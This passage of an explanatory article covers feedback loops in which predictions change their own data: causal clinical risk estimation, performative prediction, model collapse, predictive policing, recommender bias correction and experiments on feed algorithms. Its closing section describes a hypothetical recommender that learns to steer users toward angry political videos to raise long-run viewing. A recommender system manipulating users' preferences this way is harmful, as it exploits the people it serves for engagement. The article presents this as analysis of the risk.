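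If the records include severity, an analyst can calculate the risk within each severity group and then average over all 1,000 patients. This method, a simple form of G-computation, gives a risk of 12.5% if everyone receives the treatment and 25% if no one does. Another method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for their severity. One in five mild cases received the treatment, so each treated mild case counts five times, while each treated severe case counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of deaths is 5 × 5 + 80 × 1.25, or 125 in 1,000, which is again 12.5%.

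These two risks remain correct if doctors change which patients they treat. If they started treating every severe case and no mild ones, the average risk under current care would drop from 16.5% to 15%, but the risk would still be 12.5% if everyone had the treatment and 25% if no one did. For this reason, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention as a way to limit feedback loops. The estimates can still go out of date if the treatment improves.

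### What the method requires

The calculation worked because the records included the one factor that influenced both treatment and death. In general, this method assumes no unmeasured confounding, which means that after accounting for the recorded variables, treated and untreated patients would have had the same risks under the same treatment. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the analyst would have only the 17% and 16% figures and could not detect the mistake from the records.

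The data must also include similar patients who received each option. The pneumonia data probably contained very few asthma patients whom doctors had treated at home, so even a perfect record of severity would have provided little information about that choice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem assumes a more extreme version of this problem. A hospital that has always treated everyone has no records of what happens without treatment, so it would need data from elsewhere to estimate that.

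The treatment needs a clear definition. Van Geloven and colleagues observe that people often take a high risk under current care as a reason for "more aggressive" treatment, although nobody has specified what current care was or what would replace it.

Including some variables in a model makes the estimate worse. In OpenSAFELY, a study of more than 17 million adults in England, researchers fitted a model in which current smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health hides some of the harm that smoking does. It can also make non-smokers' risk look higher, because a non-smoker with lung disease is more likely to have another vulnerability, such as a genetic one. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but van Geloven and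 colleagues report that the result almost led France to leave smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

Randomised trials remove most of these difficulties because they assign treatment at random. However, they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see in practice. Routine records cover more people, but analysts need the dates treatment started and stopped, and the changing measurements that influenced those decisions.

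Often nobody has collected the right data. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict death on ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. *Prediction without intervention* describes a similar gap in models that predict missed medical appointments. A high score may trigger a reminder or other help, but clinics rarely measure whether the help worked for that patient.

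Testing is also harder because each patient receives only one option. Half of the predictions therefore have no observed outcome to compare with, and checking them requires the same causal assumptions. Both van Geloven's and van Amsterdam's teams regard a trial that randomly assigns the model to some hospitals or clinicians as the best final test.

### When an ordinary risk estimate is enough

Some uses of a prediction don't change the predicted outcome, such as estimating how many beds a hospital will need or helping a patient prepare for what is likely to happen. Van Geloven and colleagues accept ordinary models for care planning and psychological support, and Balcarcel and colleagues accept them for assessing risk when the result doesn't influence treatment. For these purposes, the risk under current care is the right quantity to predict, as long as care stays roughly the same.

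Ordinary models can also help allocate treatment if its benefit rises with risk. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* assumes that extra attention from staff prevents 10% of readmissions, whoever the patient is. Helping 100 patients with a 40% risk would then prevent four readmissions, while helping 100 with a 10% risk would prevent one. If staff can help only 100 people, they should choose those at highest risk, and they don't need a separate prediction for each option to do so.

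Such a weak intervention also distorts the data less. If it prevented 10% of the high-risk deaths in the invented hospital, 45 patients would die instead of 50, and the AUC would drop only from 0.66 to 0.64. A hospital may reasonably decide that an error this small doesn't justify the data and assumptions that prediction under intervention requires.

But benefit doesn't always rise with risk. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, while a patient who has already had a transplant might benefit from it despite a high risk of death. An ordinary model could predict the same risk for both patients, even though only one should be offered ECMO.

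## Does retraining on the changed data solve the problem?

A hospital whose risk model has become less accurate would normally retrain it on recent patients. This makes sense if the cause is a new virus or an ageing population, since those changes would have happened without the model. But if the model altered the data, the retrained model will alter them again, and may be out of date as soon as staff start using it.

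In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining catches up with the changes it causes. The underlying worry dates back to at least 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any influential forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

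### A model that changes its own data

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For a lender that uses the model to set interest rates, D(θ) would describe who applies for loans and who defaults. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution stays the same whichever model is deployed.

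A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A developer can check stability by comparing models on that same data, but checking optimality requires comparing each model on the data that it would itself produce.

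Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the loss on a data point z is θ²/2 − zθ, and deploying the model gives z a mean of 1 + 0.25θ. On data with a mean of m, the average loss is lowest at θ = m, so each round of retraining sets θ to the mean of the latest data. If the first model has θ = 0, the data have a mean of 1, so the second model has θ = 1. Deploying the second model raises the mean to 1.25, so the third model has θ = 1.25. With further retraining, θ approaches about 1.33, where it equals the mean of the data that the model produces.

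The performative risk in this example is θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ, which simplifies to 0.25θ² − θ. It is −0.89 at the stable model, θ = 1.33, and its minimum is −1, at θ = 2. Retraining would not lead to that better model, and would move away from it even if somebody deployed it. At θ = 2 the data have a mean of 1.5, so the next model would be θ = 1.5, and further retraining would bring θ back toward 1.33.

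### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other.
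- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. If the curve is nearly flat at the bottom, a slight change in the data can move the best model a long way.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

When the data move by some distance, the best model moves by at most β/γ times that distance. That change in the model then moves the data by at most ε times as much. Each change in the model is therefore at most εβ/γ times the previous one. If that ratio is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero. In the example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each change is a quarter of the one before.

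The table shows what happens in the same example if z responds differently to the model. Sensitivity is the size of the response, ignoring its sign.

| Change in the mean of z per unit of θ | Successive models after θ = 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, 1.33 | Settles at 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows without limit |

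The negative responses are self-defeating predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers leaving a concert down the fastest road that the road becomes congested.

Retraining can fail even when the data respond only weakly to the model, if the loss has the wrong shape. Perdomo and colleagues describe a loss that is a straight line, where retraining makes the model jump between the two ends of its allowed range however weakly the data respond. They also show that retraining can fail if the loss is curved but not smooth. If the data respond abruptly, there may be no stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0.

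If a condition fails, retraining may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem doesn't cover most of the largest models in use, because the loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex in its parameters.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory also assumes the data respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But borrowers who defaulted because of last year's interest rates still have damaged credit records this year. The theory also assumes that developers see everyone's outcome, whereas a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can undermine the guarantee of convergence.

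### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to change it. Developers can test for stability by retraining and checking whether the new model does better on the current data. They have no comparable test for optimality, because current data generally don't show how the world would respond to a different model.

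Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly to the model. The two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. In the worked example, if θ can range from 0 to 2, L is 2, the bound is 1 and the actual gap is 0.67. With stronger responses the bound becomes too loose to be useful, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, which lets developers search for the optimum in small steps. Each step may still require deploying a slightly different model to see how people react.

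A lower performative risk isn't always better for the people concerned. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose there are two equally large groups of borrowers, and that if the model predicted 50% for both, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default. Each percentage point the prediction moves above or below 50% shifts the true rate 0.2 points in the same direction. With squared error as the loss, the stable model predicts 62.5% for the riskier group, and 62.5% of them default. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, although only 63.3% default. Its predictions are too extreme, but they push the default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and causes more defaults in the riskier group.

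Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average loss on the data that the current model produces. Learning reduces this part by fitting the model to that data. The part in brackets is the effect of changing the data, and steering lowers the loss through this part. In the worked example, replacing the stable model, 1.33, with the optimal one, 2, raises the loss on the current data from −0.89 to −0.67. But the change also raises the mean of z from 1.33 to 1.5, which lowers the loss by 0.33, to −1, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

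Whether steering reduces performative risk can depend on parts of the loss that have no effect on ordinary training. Adding z²/2 to the loss in the example turns it into squared error, (z − θ)²/2. Retraining takes the same steps as before, because the new term doesn't contain θ. But if the model affects only the mean of z, the optimum moves to 1.33, which is also the stable model. A developer who minimises performative risk therefore has to choose the loss more carefully, because it now determines which changes in the world count as improvements.

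The ability to steer also depends on a company's reach. To measure this, *Performative Power* (2022) defines a company's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by any action open to it, such as altering a ranking algorithm. This is potential influence, so a company can have a lot of it without using it.

An experiment with a single action gives a minimum value. In search advertising, Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) found that showing an advertisement in the top slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233. The calculation assumes that one user's clicks don't influence another's, which is reasonable for searches over a short period.

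In a simple economic model, performative power is highest for a monopoly, rises if the company can personalise its predictions, and falls if users have alternatives. It drops to zero if two companies offer perfectly interchangeable services, though few real services are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest measuring performative power in competition cases, such as the European Commission's case against Google for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than its rivals'.

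### What survives strong feedback

The 2020 theorem treats a model's influence on the data as a small disturbance, but on a large platform it may be the main factor. In July 2026, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can still recover useful information. The proof assumes that the outcome has at least some component that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls a stable signal. For a video platform that predicts watch time, it might be a video's quality:

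average watch time = a × quality + b × predicted watch time

Here a is the strength of the signal and b is the model's influence, which exists because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If b is between −1 and 1, each round of ordinary retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by b. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so how prominently a video is displayed matters far more than its quality. Retraining still converges to predictions proportional to quality, but it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error.

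If b is greater than 1, ordinary retraining diverges. Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions, a technique called regularisation that developers normally use to stop models from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, the multiplier becomes b/(1 + δ). If a is 1 and b is 3, a penalty of 6 reduces the multiplier to 3/7, and the predictions settle at a quarter of quality. These predictions are inaccurate forecasts of watch time, but they rank the videos correctly. Without the penalty, the only model that retraining would leave unchanged predicts −0.5 times quality. Its predictions match the data it produces, but it ranks the videos in reverse. Another remedy, which works for any positive b, is to rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each round.

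These results are encouraging for systems that only need a ranking, but the ranking is safe only if the model influences every item equally. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and an influence of 0.2, while video B has a signal of 0.6 and an influence of 0.8, perhaps because its audience depends more on the home page. Without a penalty, Hardt's formula predicts 1.25 for A and 3 for B, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. A penalty of 2 changes the predictions to 0.36 and 0.27, which restores the right order. A platform that doesn't know how much its influence varies can't be sure that its penalty is large enough. The proof also requires the platform to keep collecting data on every kind of item, which it can't do if it stops showing some of them.

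### Errors that carry over between rounds

Developers estimate each model from a limited sample, so each contains some error. In ordinary statistics, that error affects only the current estimate, but under performativity the flawed model also changes the data for the next round, as Gao, Wen and colleagues explain in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026). A new model's error is therefore the sum of its own sampling error and the effect of earlier errors on the data.

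In the worked example, a quarter of each round's error carries over to the next. If s is the standard error from sampling in a single round, the total standard error levels off at s/√(1 − 0.25²), about 3% larger than s. If 90% of the error carried over, the total would level off at 2.3 times s. A standard 95% confidence interval based on s would then contain the true stable value only about 61% of the time, even after many rounds.

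Gao and colleagues found substantial shortfalls of this kind in experiments. One used data from a study of an educational programme, with simulated feedback between predictions and students' results. In another, a language-model router's choices determined which responses were available for its later training. The standard intervals were nearly accurate for the best model on the latest data, but not for the model that retraining was approaching. To correct for this, the researchers estimate how strongly the data respond to the model, partly by deploying slightly different versions of it. Developers who have never varied their model may not have the data for this estimate.

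### Updating a clinical risk score

When doctors act on a clinical risk score, they often prevent the outcomes it predicts, so a new score trained on their patients estimates only the risk that remains after treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* compares this to flu vaccination. People at high risk get vaccinated, their risk falls, and a new assessment wrongly suggests that they no longer need the vaccine.

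*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors adjust the strength of treatment in proportion to the score, giving half-strength treatment at a score of 30%. The original score of 50% prompts strong treatment, which reduces the risk to 17%. After retraining, the score is therefore 17%, which prompts so little treatment that the risk rises to 39%. Later scores are 39%, 24%, 34% and 27%, and they eventually settle at 30%. That score is accurate, because the patient's risk under the resulting treatment is 30%. But doctors are then giving half-strength treatment to someone whose risk could be 10% with full treatment.

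If doctors instead give full treatment to anyone with a score above 20% and none to anyone below, the patient's score keeps alternating between 50% and 10%, and the patient gets treatment only under every other version of the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* proves that the score will usually alternate forever if, near the stable score, a one-point increase in the score lowers the later risk by at least one point. It also shows that a better method of fitting the score can produce worse observed performance, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

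One possible solution is to give the new model the old score as an input, so it can learn how the score affected outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* tested this in a simulation based on breast cancer data. It helped, but the results depended heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions. A more basic obstacle is that if the old score was a fixed formula, patients with the same recorded data always had the same score, so it may not be possible to separate the score's effect from that of the underlying data using the records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the method can work if the earlier predictions included deliberate randomness or took only a few distinct values.

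### Holding some patients back

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients using the best practice available without a score, and developers train the next version of the model on their outcomes. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

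The holdout set must be large enough to train a good score, but everyone in it goes without the benefit of the current one. If N is the number of patients and n the number in the holdout set, the total cost is:

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n training cases. Suppose k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 100/n, so a score trained on 100 patients is no better than no score. The best holdout set is then about 3,160 patients (3.2%) in a population of 100,000, and 10,000 patients (1%) in a population of a million.

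The researchers also prove a general result for a population whose true risks keep changing. If developers update the score more often as the population grows, the total loss from inaccurate or missing scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. A population 1,000 times larger would have about 100 times the loss. If developers train on treated patients or never update the score, the loss grows at least in proportion to the population, because extra data don't remove the bias. Regulation may limit the advantage of frequent updates. At the time of the study, the European Union treated each updated score as a new product that needed approval, which made frequent updates difficult.

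The researchers' main example, the ASPRE score for pre-eclampsia, shows the ethical problem with a holdout set. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, and doctors use the score to decide which women should take aspirin, which lowers the risk of the condition but has slight risks of its own. Women in a holdout set would have no score, so doctors would target aspirin less well and more of the women would develop pre-eclampsia. In most clinical trials, doctors justify a control group by their uncertainty about which treatment is better, but here the designers expect the holdout group to do worse.

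Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternative is an inaccurate score for everyone. They accept that a holdout set is wrong where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable, and consider it easier to defend for less serious conditions such as tooth decay. Their argument is strongest if there is no other way to correct the bias. They acknowledge that good treatment records might make a correction possible, but doubt that records can show how much the score influenced a decision. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a similar but more general trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. But they also prove that retraining on altered samples can improve the guarantees on a model's performance.

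A holdout set also solves only part of the problem. It removes the influence of the score, but doctors still use their own judgement to treat these patients. A pneumonia model trained on a holdout set could still learn that asthma is protective, because hospitals would still send patients with asthma to intensive care. Doctors who have used the score for years may also have learned which patients it flags, and may treat similar patients in the holdout set accordingly. Assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the score would reduce this effect, if the doctors without it haven't already learned from it.

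### Training language models on generated text

Language models can also change their own training data, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. According to Hardt, several 2024 studies found that repeated training on generated text can make a model degenerate, which researchers call model collapse. One symptom is that the model stops producing some of what appeared in the original data.

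Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, and each new model learns only from 1,000 words written by the previous one. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in that sample. A model that copies the observed frequencies will then never use it, so no later model can learn it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer words and facts.

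Other studies from 2024 found that developers can prevent this decline by adding fresh real data in each round or by keeping a store of it. Hardt's 2026 analysis, which treats real text as the stable signal, helps to explain why. If a share λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the gap between the model and real text by λ. With only 10% real text, less than a tenth of the original gap remains after 22 rounds. The gap still closes eventually if the real share shrinks slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains permanently.

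The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model trained entirely on its own output would stay exactly the same, so the theory leaves out the errors that cause collapse. Calculating how errors carry over from round to round suggests that real data limit those errors too. Without any real text, each round's sampling error adds to all the earlier ones, and the model keeps drifting. With 10% real text, the typical error levels off at about 2.3 times the error from a single round.

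Developers often add new text to a growing pool instead of replacing the old text. Hardt shows that this makes the correction much slower. Suppose each round adds as much text as the original pool contained, 10% of it real and 90% generated. After 100 rounds, about 66% of the original gap remains, whereas almost none would remain if developers replaced the whole training set each time. Keeping the original pool is still useful if it was entirely real, because there was no gap to close and the real text helps to prevent one. Slow correction matters more if the pool was flawed from the start or has become outdated.

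These results depend on developers knowing which text is real. If they take 10% of each training set from recent web pages, and models wrote half of those pages, only 5% of the training set is real text. Removing 90% of the gap would then take about 45 rounds instead of 22.

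## What do recommender systems learn from choices they have shaped?

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts each user sees, and they usually train on how users responded to earlier recommendations. Unlike text generated by a language model, the clicks in this data all come from real people, but the system influenced many of those clicks by deciding what people could click on.

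A recommender system and its users form a feedback loop. The system scores the available items for a user and ranks them. The user picks something from near the top of the list, because a catalogue of a million items is too long to look through. The platform logs the choice as a sign of what the user likes. The next model then trains on the log and produces a new ranking.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that it is hard to tell which logged choices reflect a user's own preferences and which reflect the recommendations. Their simulations multiply an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its position in the list, to approximate how click rates fall further down. An item in tenth place then needs more than six times the appeal of the item in first place to be clicked instead.

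### Unseen items and changed tastes

Suppose a listener likes jazz best and pop second, but a music service recommends only pop and rock. The listener plays pop, and the log contains no evidence about jazz, even though the listener would choose jazz if the service offered it. This is exposure bias, in which the data cover only the items people had a chance to see.

After a year of pop, though, the listener might really prefer it. A model that predicts pop would then be right, even though earlier recommendations helped create the preference. Exposure bias could produce the same log, but the model would then be wrong about what the listener wants now. Better data can correct that mistake but can't establish whether the service should have changed the listener's taste.

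### Patrols that determine the crime figures

A clear example of exposure bias comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police district with one officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day, the model draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Patrols don't affect the crime rate in this model, so any error comes from where the officer looks.

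Even if the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the records may never show it. The long-run share of balls for each neighbourhood is random, and its probabilities depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, A's final share is as likely to be around 90% as around 50%.

The result is worse if the rates differ slightly. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share will approach 100%.

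They also simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, using police records as the starting point and estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The neighbourhood with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Residents' crime reports reduce the error because they don't depend on where officers are. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, their formula gives that neighbourhood about 60% of patrols. In practice, reporting rates vary by area and type of crime, so the error could be larger.

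The loop runs away because the model counts crimes without allowing for the number of patrols that looked for them.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

A recommender system that ranks items by raw clicks makes the same mistake. Suppose item A has a 90% chance of appearing on each page view and item B has a 10% chance. Over 1,000 page views, A appears 900 times and gets 90 clicks, while B appears 100 times and gets 20. A ranks first by raw clicks. Dividing each item's clicks by its chance of appearing estimates how many clicks it would have received if it had appeared on all 1,000 page views, which is 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 20 / 0.1 = 200 for B.

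Researchers who study recommender systems call this inverse propensity weighting. It is the same method as the inverse probability weighting that analysts use on hospital records. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use it to estimate an average over every combination of user and item, including those missing from the data:

estimated average = (1 / N) × sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over the observed combinations

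N is the total number of combinations, and yᵢ is the quantity of interest, such as a click or a prediction error. The propensity pᵢ is the chance that combination i enters the data. A combination with a propensity of 0.1 enters the data one time in ten and is then given a weight of ten, so on average it contributes its true value.

For items A and B, dividing clicks by appearances would give the same ranking as weighting. Weighting becomes more useful if the system shows an item mainly to people who are likely to click. Suppose 20% of fans and 2% of other users click on an item when they see it, and the system shows it to 90% of 500 fans and 10% of 500 other users. The item gets 91 clicks from 500 appearances, a rate of 18.2%. The weighted estimate is 90 / 0.9 + 1 / 0.1 = 110 clicks per 1,000 users, or 11%, which is the rate if everyone saw the item.

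Ensign and colleagues correct the policing model in a similar way, by discarding records. If 90% of patrols go to A, they discard 90% of the crimes officers find there and 10% of the crimes officers find in B. This made the urn model converge to the right shares. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the correction brought the predictions close to the right ratio on average, but they remained noisy.

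Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on film ratings. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings, so that they had a complete set, and then revealed about 5% of them, mostly high ones. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, for a true average error of 0.102 stars. Another wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, for a true average error of 0.026 stars. Without weighting, the errors estimated from the revealed ratings were 0.011 and 0.173 stars, respectively, so the worse predictions appeared better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

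The gains on real data varied. The researchers trained models on ratings of songs people had chosen themselves and tested them on ratings of randomly selected songs. Weighting reduced the average error from 1.15 to 0.81 points on a five-point scale. In a similar test with coats from an online shop, it reduced the error only from 0.92 to 0.86.

### What weighting needs, and what exploration costs

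Weighting can't help with an item that the system never showed, because its propensity is zero and there are no clicks to weight. A system that always displays its highest-scoring items gives every other item a propensity of zero.

The method also fails if the propensities are wrong. If the platform estimated B's chance of appearing at 30% when it was really 10%, B's weighted total would be 67 and A would rank first again. A platform that chooses items at random can record the probabilities it used, but it may not know whether a user noticed an item on the screen. When users find items for themselves, the platform has to estimate the propensities. Two surveys, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) and *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), describe this estimation as an unsolved problem. The later one notes that researchers can check estimated propensities only indirectly,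 by seeing whether the recommendations improve.

Schnabel and colleagues are more optimistic, because weighting by even poor estimates of the propensities worked better than not weighting in their film experiments. But in those experiments, the chance of seeing a rating depended only on the rating itself, as their estimation method assumed. On real platforms, it probably depends on other factors too.

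Small propensities also make the results less precise. With 100 appearances and a 20% click rate, B's standard error is 4 clicks, which becomes 40 after weighting, compared with 10 for A. If an item has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing, a single click on it counts as 1,000.

Random exploration, or showing some items at random, provides known propensities and data on neglected items, but users see worse recommendations in the meantime. If a platform's best item has a 20% click rate and its average item has a 2% rate, giving 10% of page views to random items would reduce the expected clicks per 1,000 views from 200 to 182.

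Exploring a large catalogue takes many page views. Showing each of 100,000 items 100 times takes 10 million, and an item with a 2% click rate would still have a 13% chance of getting no clicks. A platform can use fewer views by randomising only among items with high scores, but it learns nothing about items that the current model wrongly scores low.

### Do recommendations make people more alike?

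Early evidence on the long-run effects of this loop came mostly from simulations. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared several recommender systems with an ideal one that knew those tastes. When the systems trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal system, but the difference soon disappeared. When the systems retrained every round, the overlap rose above the ideal system's level and kept growing, but users' benefit did not increase to match. The users who benefited least tended to become most like their nearest neighbours.

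The simulation kept users' tastes fixed, so it shows that behaviour can become more uniform while what people want stays the same. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced this uniformity and increased the benefit to users.

Later simulations give less consistent results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase records and found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the first finding after simulating two years of shopping and music listening. Users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption than those who followed them less, but consumption became less varied over time however often users followed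 recommendations.

That decline is weak evidence that recommendations narrow people's choices, because the researchers report it at every simulated rate of following recommendations, including zero. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from the items they had consumed most often, which probably explains some of the narrowing.

The evidence that recommendations concentrate demand is stronger, but the effect depends on the system and the market. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration. It is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all the demand. With one system, the coefficient for Amazon purchases was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. The differences were much smaller for music listening.

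### Experiments with real users

Two of the three researchers behind the 2017 simulation later helped test recommendations on people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. A slanted system offered three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that didn't, while a balanced system offered two of each. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

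The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their political attitudes. A platform could therefore collect very different viewing data from people whose opinions had hardly changed. However, each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects from months of use or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

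*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on the social network X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, so some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used. They paid the users to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks.

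| Outcome after seven weeks | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to algorithm | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

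Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect. It didn't detectably change which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see under each setting. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feeds. Political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3%, respectively. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%.

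The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. By the end, the chronological feeds of these users contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A chronological feed therefore doesn't reliably show what someone would have chosen without the algorithm. For the same reason, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as a large study of Facebook and Instagram did in 2020, can miss effects the algorithm has already had.

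Another possible explanation is that users who started with the chronological feed reacted differently because most of them had chosen it over the default algorithmic feed. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference, but unrecorded characteristics could still contribute to it. The results also come from only one platform in one summer.

Research on other platforms also points to limited effects. *Consensus or conflict*, a 2026 review, concludes that the evidence supports a narrowing of the content people see more than it supports complete isolation from other views. Liu and colleagues describe earlier YouTube audits that used automated accounts. One found that recommendations directed right-wing users to extreme content. Another found that an account's history of watching extremist videos stopped affecting its recommendations soon after it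 switched to moderate ones.

### When changing the user pays

A recommender system may also have an incentive to change what people want. Suppose a user watches 30 minutes of varied videos a day. If the system showed only angry political videos, the user would watch for 20 minutes a day at first, but after two weeks would develop a taste for them and watch for 60.

A system that maximises today's viewing will choose the varied videos. Over 60 days, the varied videos produce 1,800 minutes of viewing and the political videos produce 14 × 20 + 46 × 60 = 3,040 minutes, so a system that maximises the 60-day total will choose the political videos. Training only has to reinforce whichever sequence of recommendations led to more viewing, so the system doesn't need a concept of manipulation to do this.

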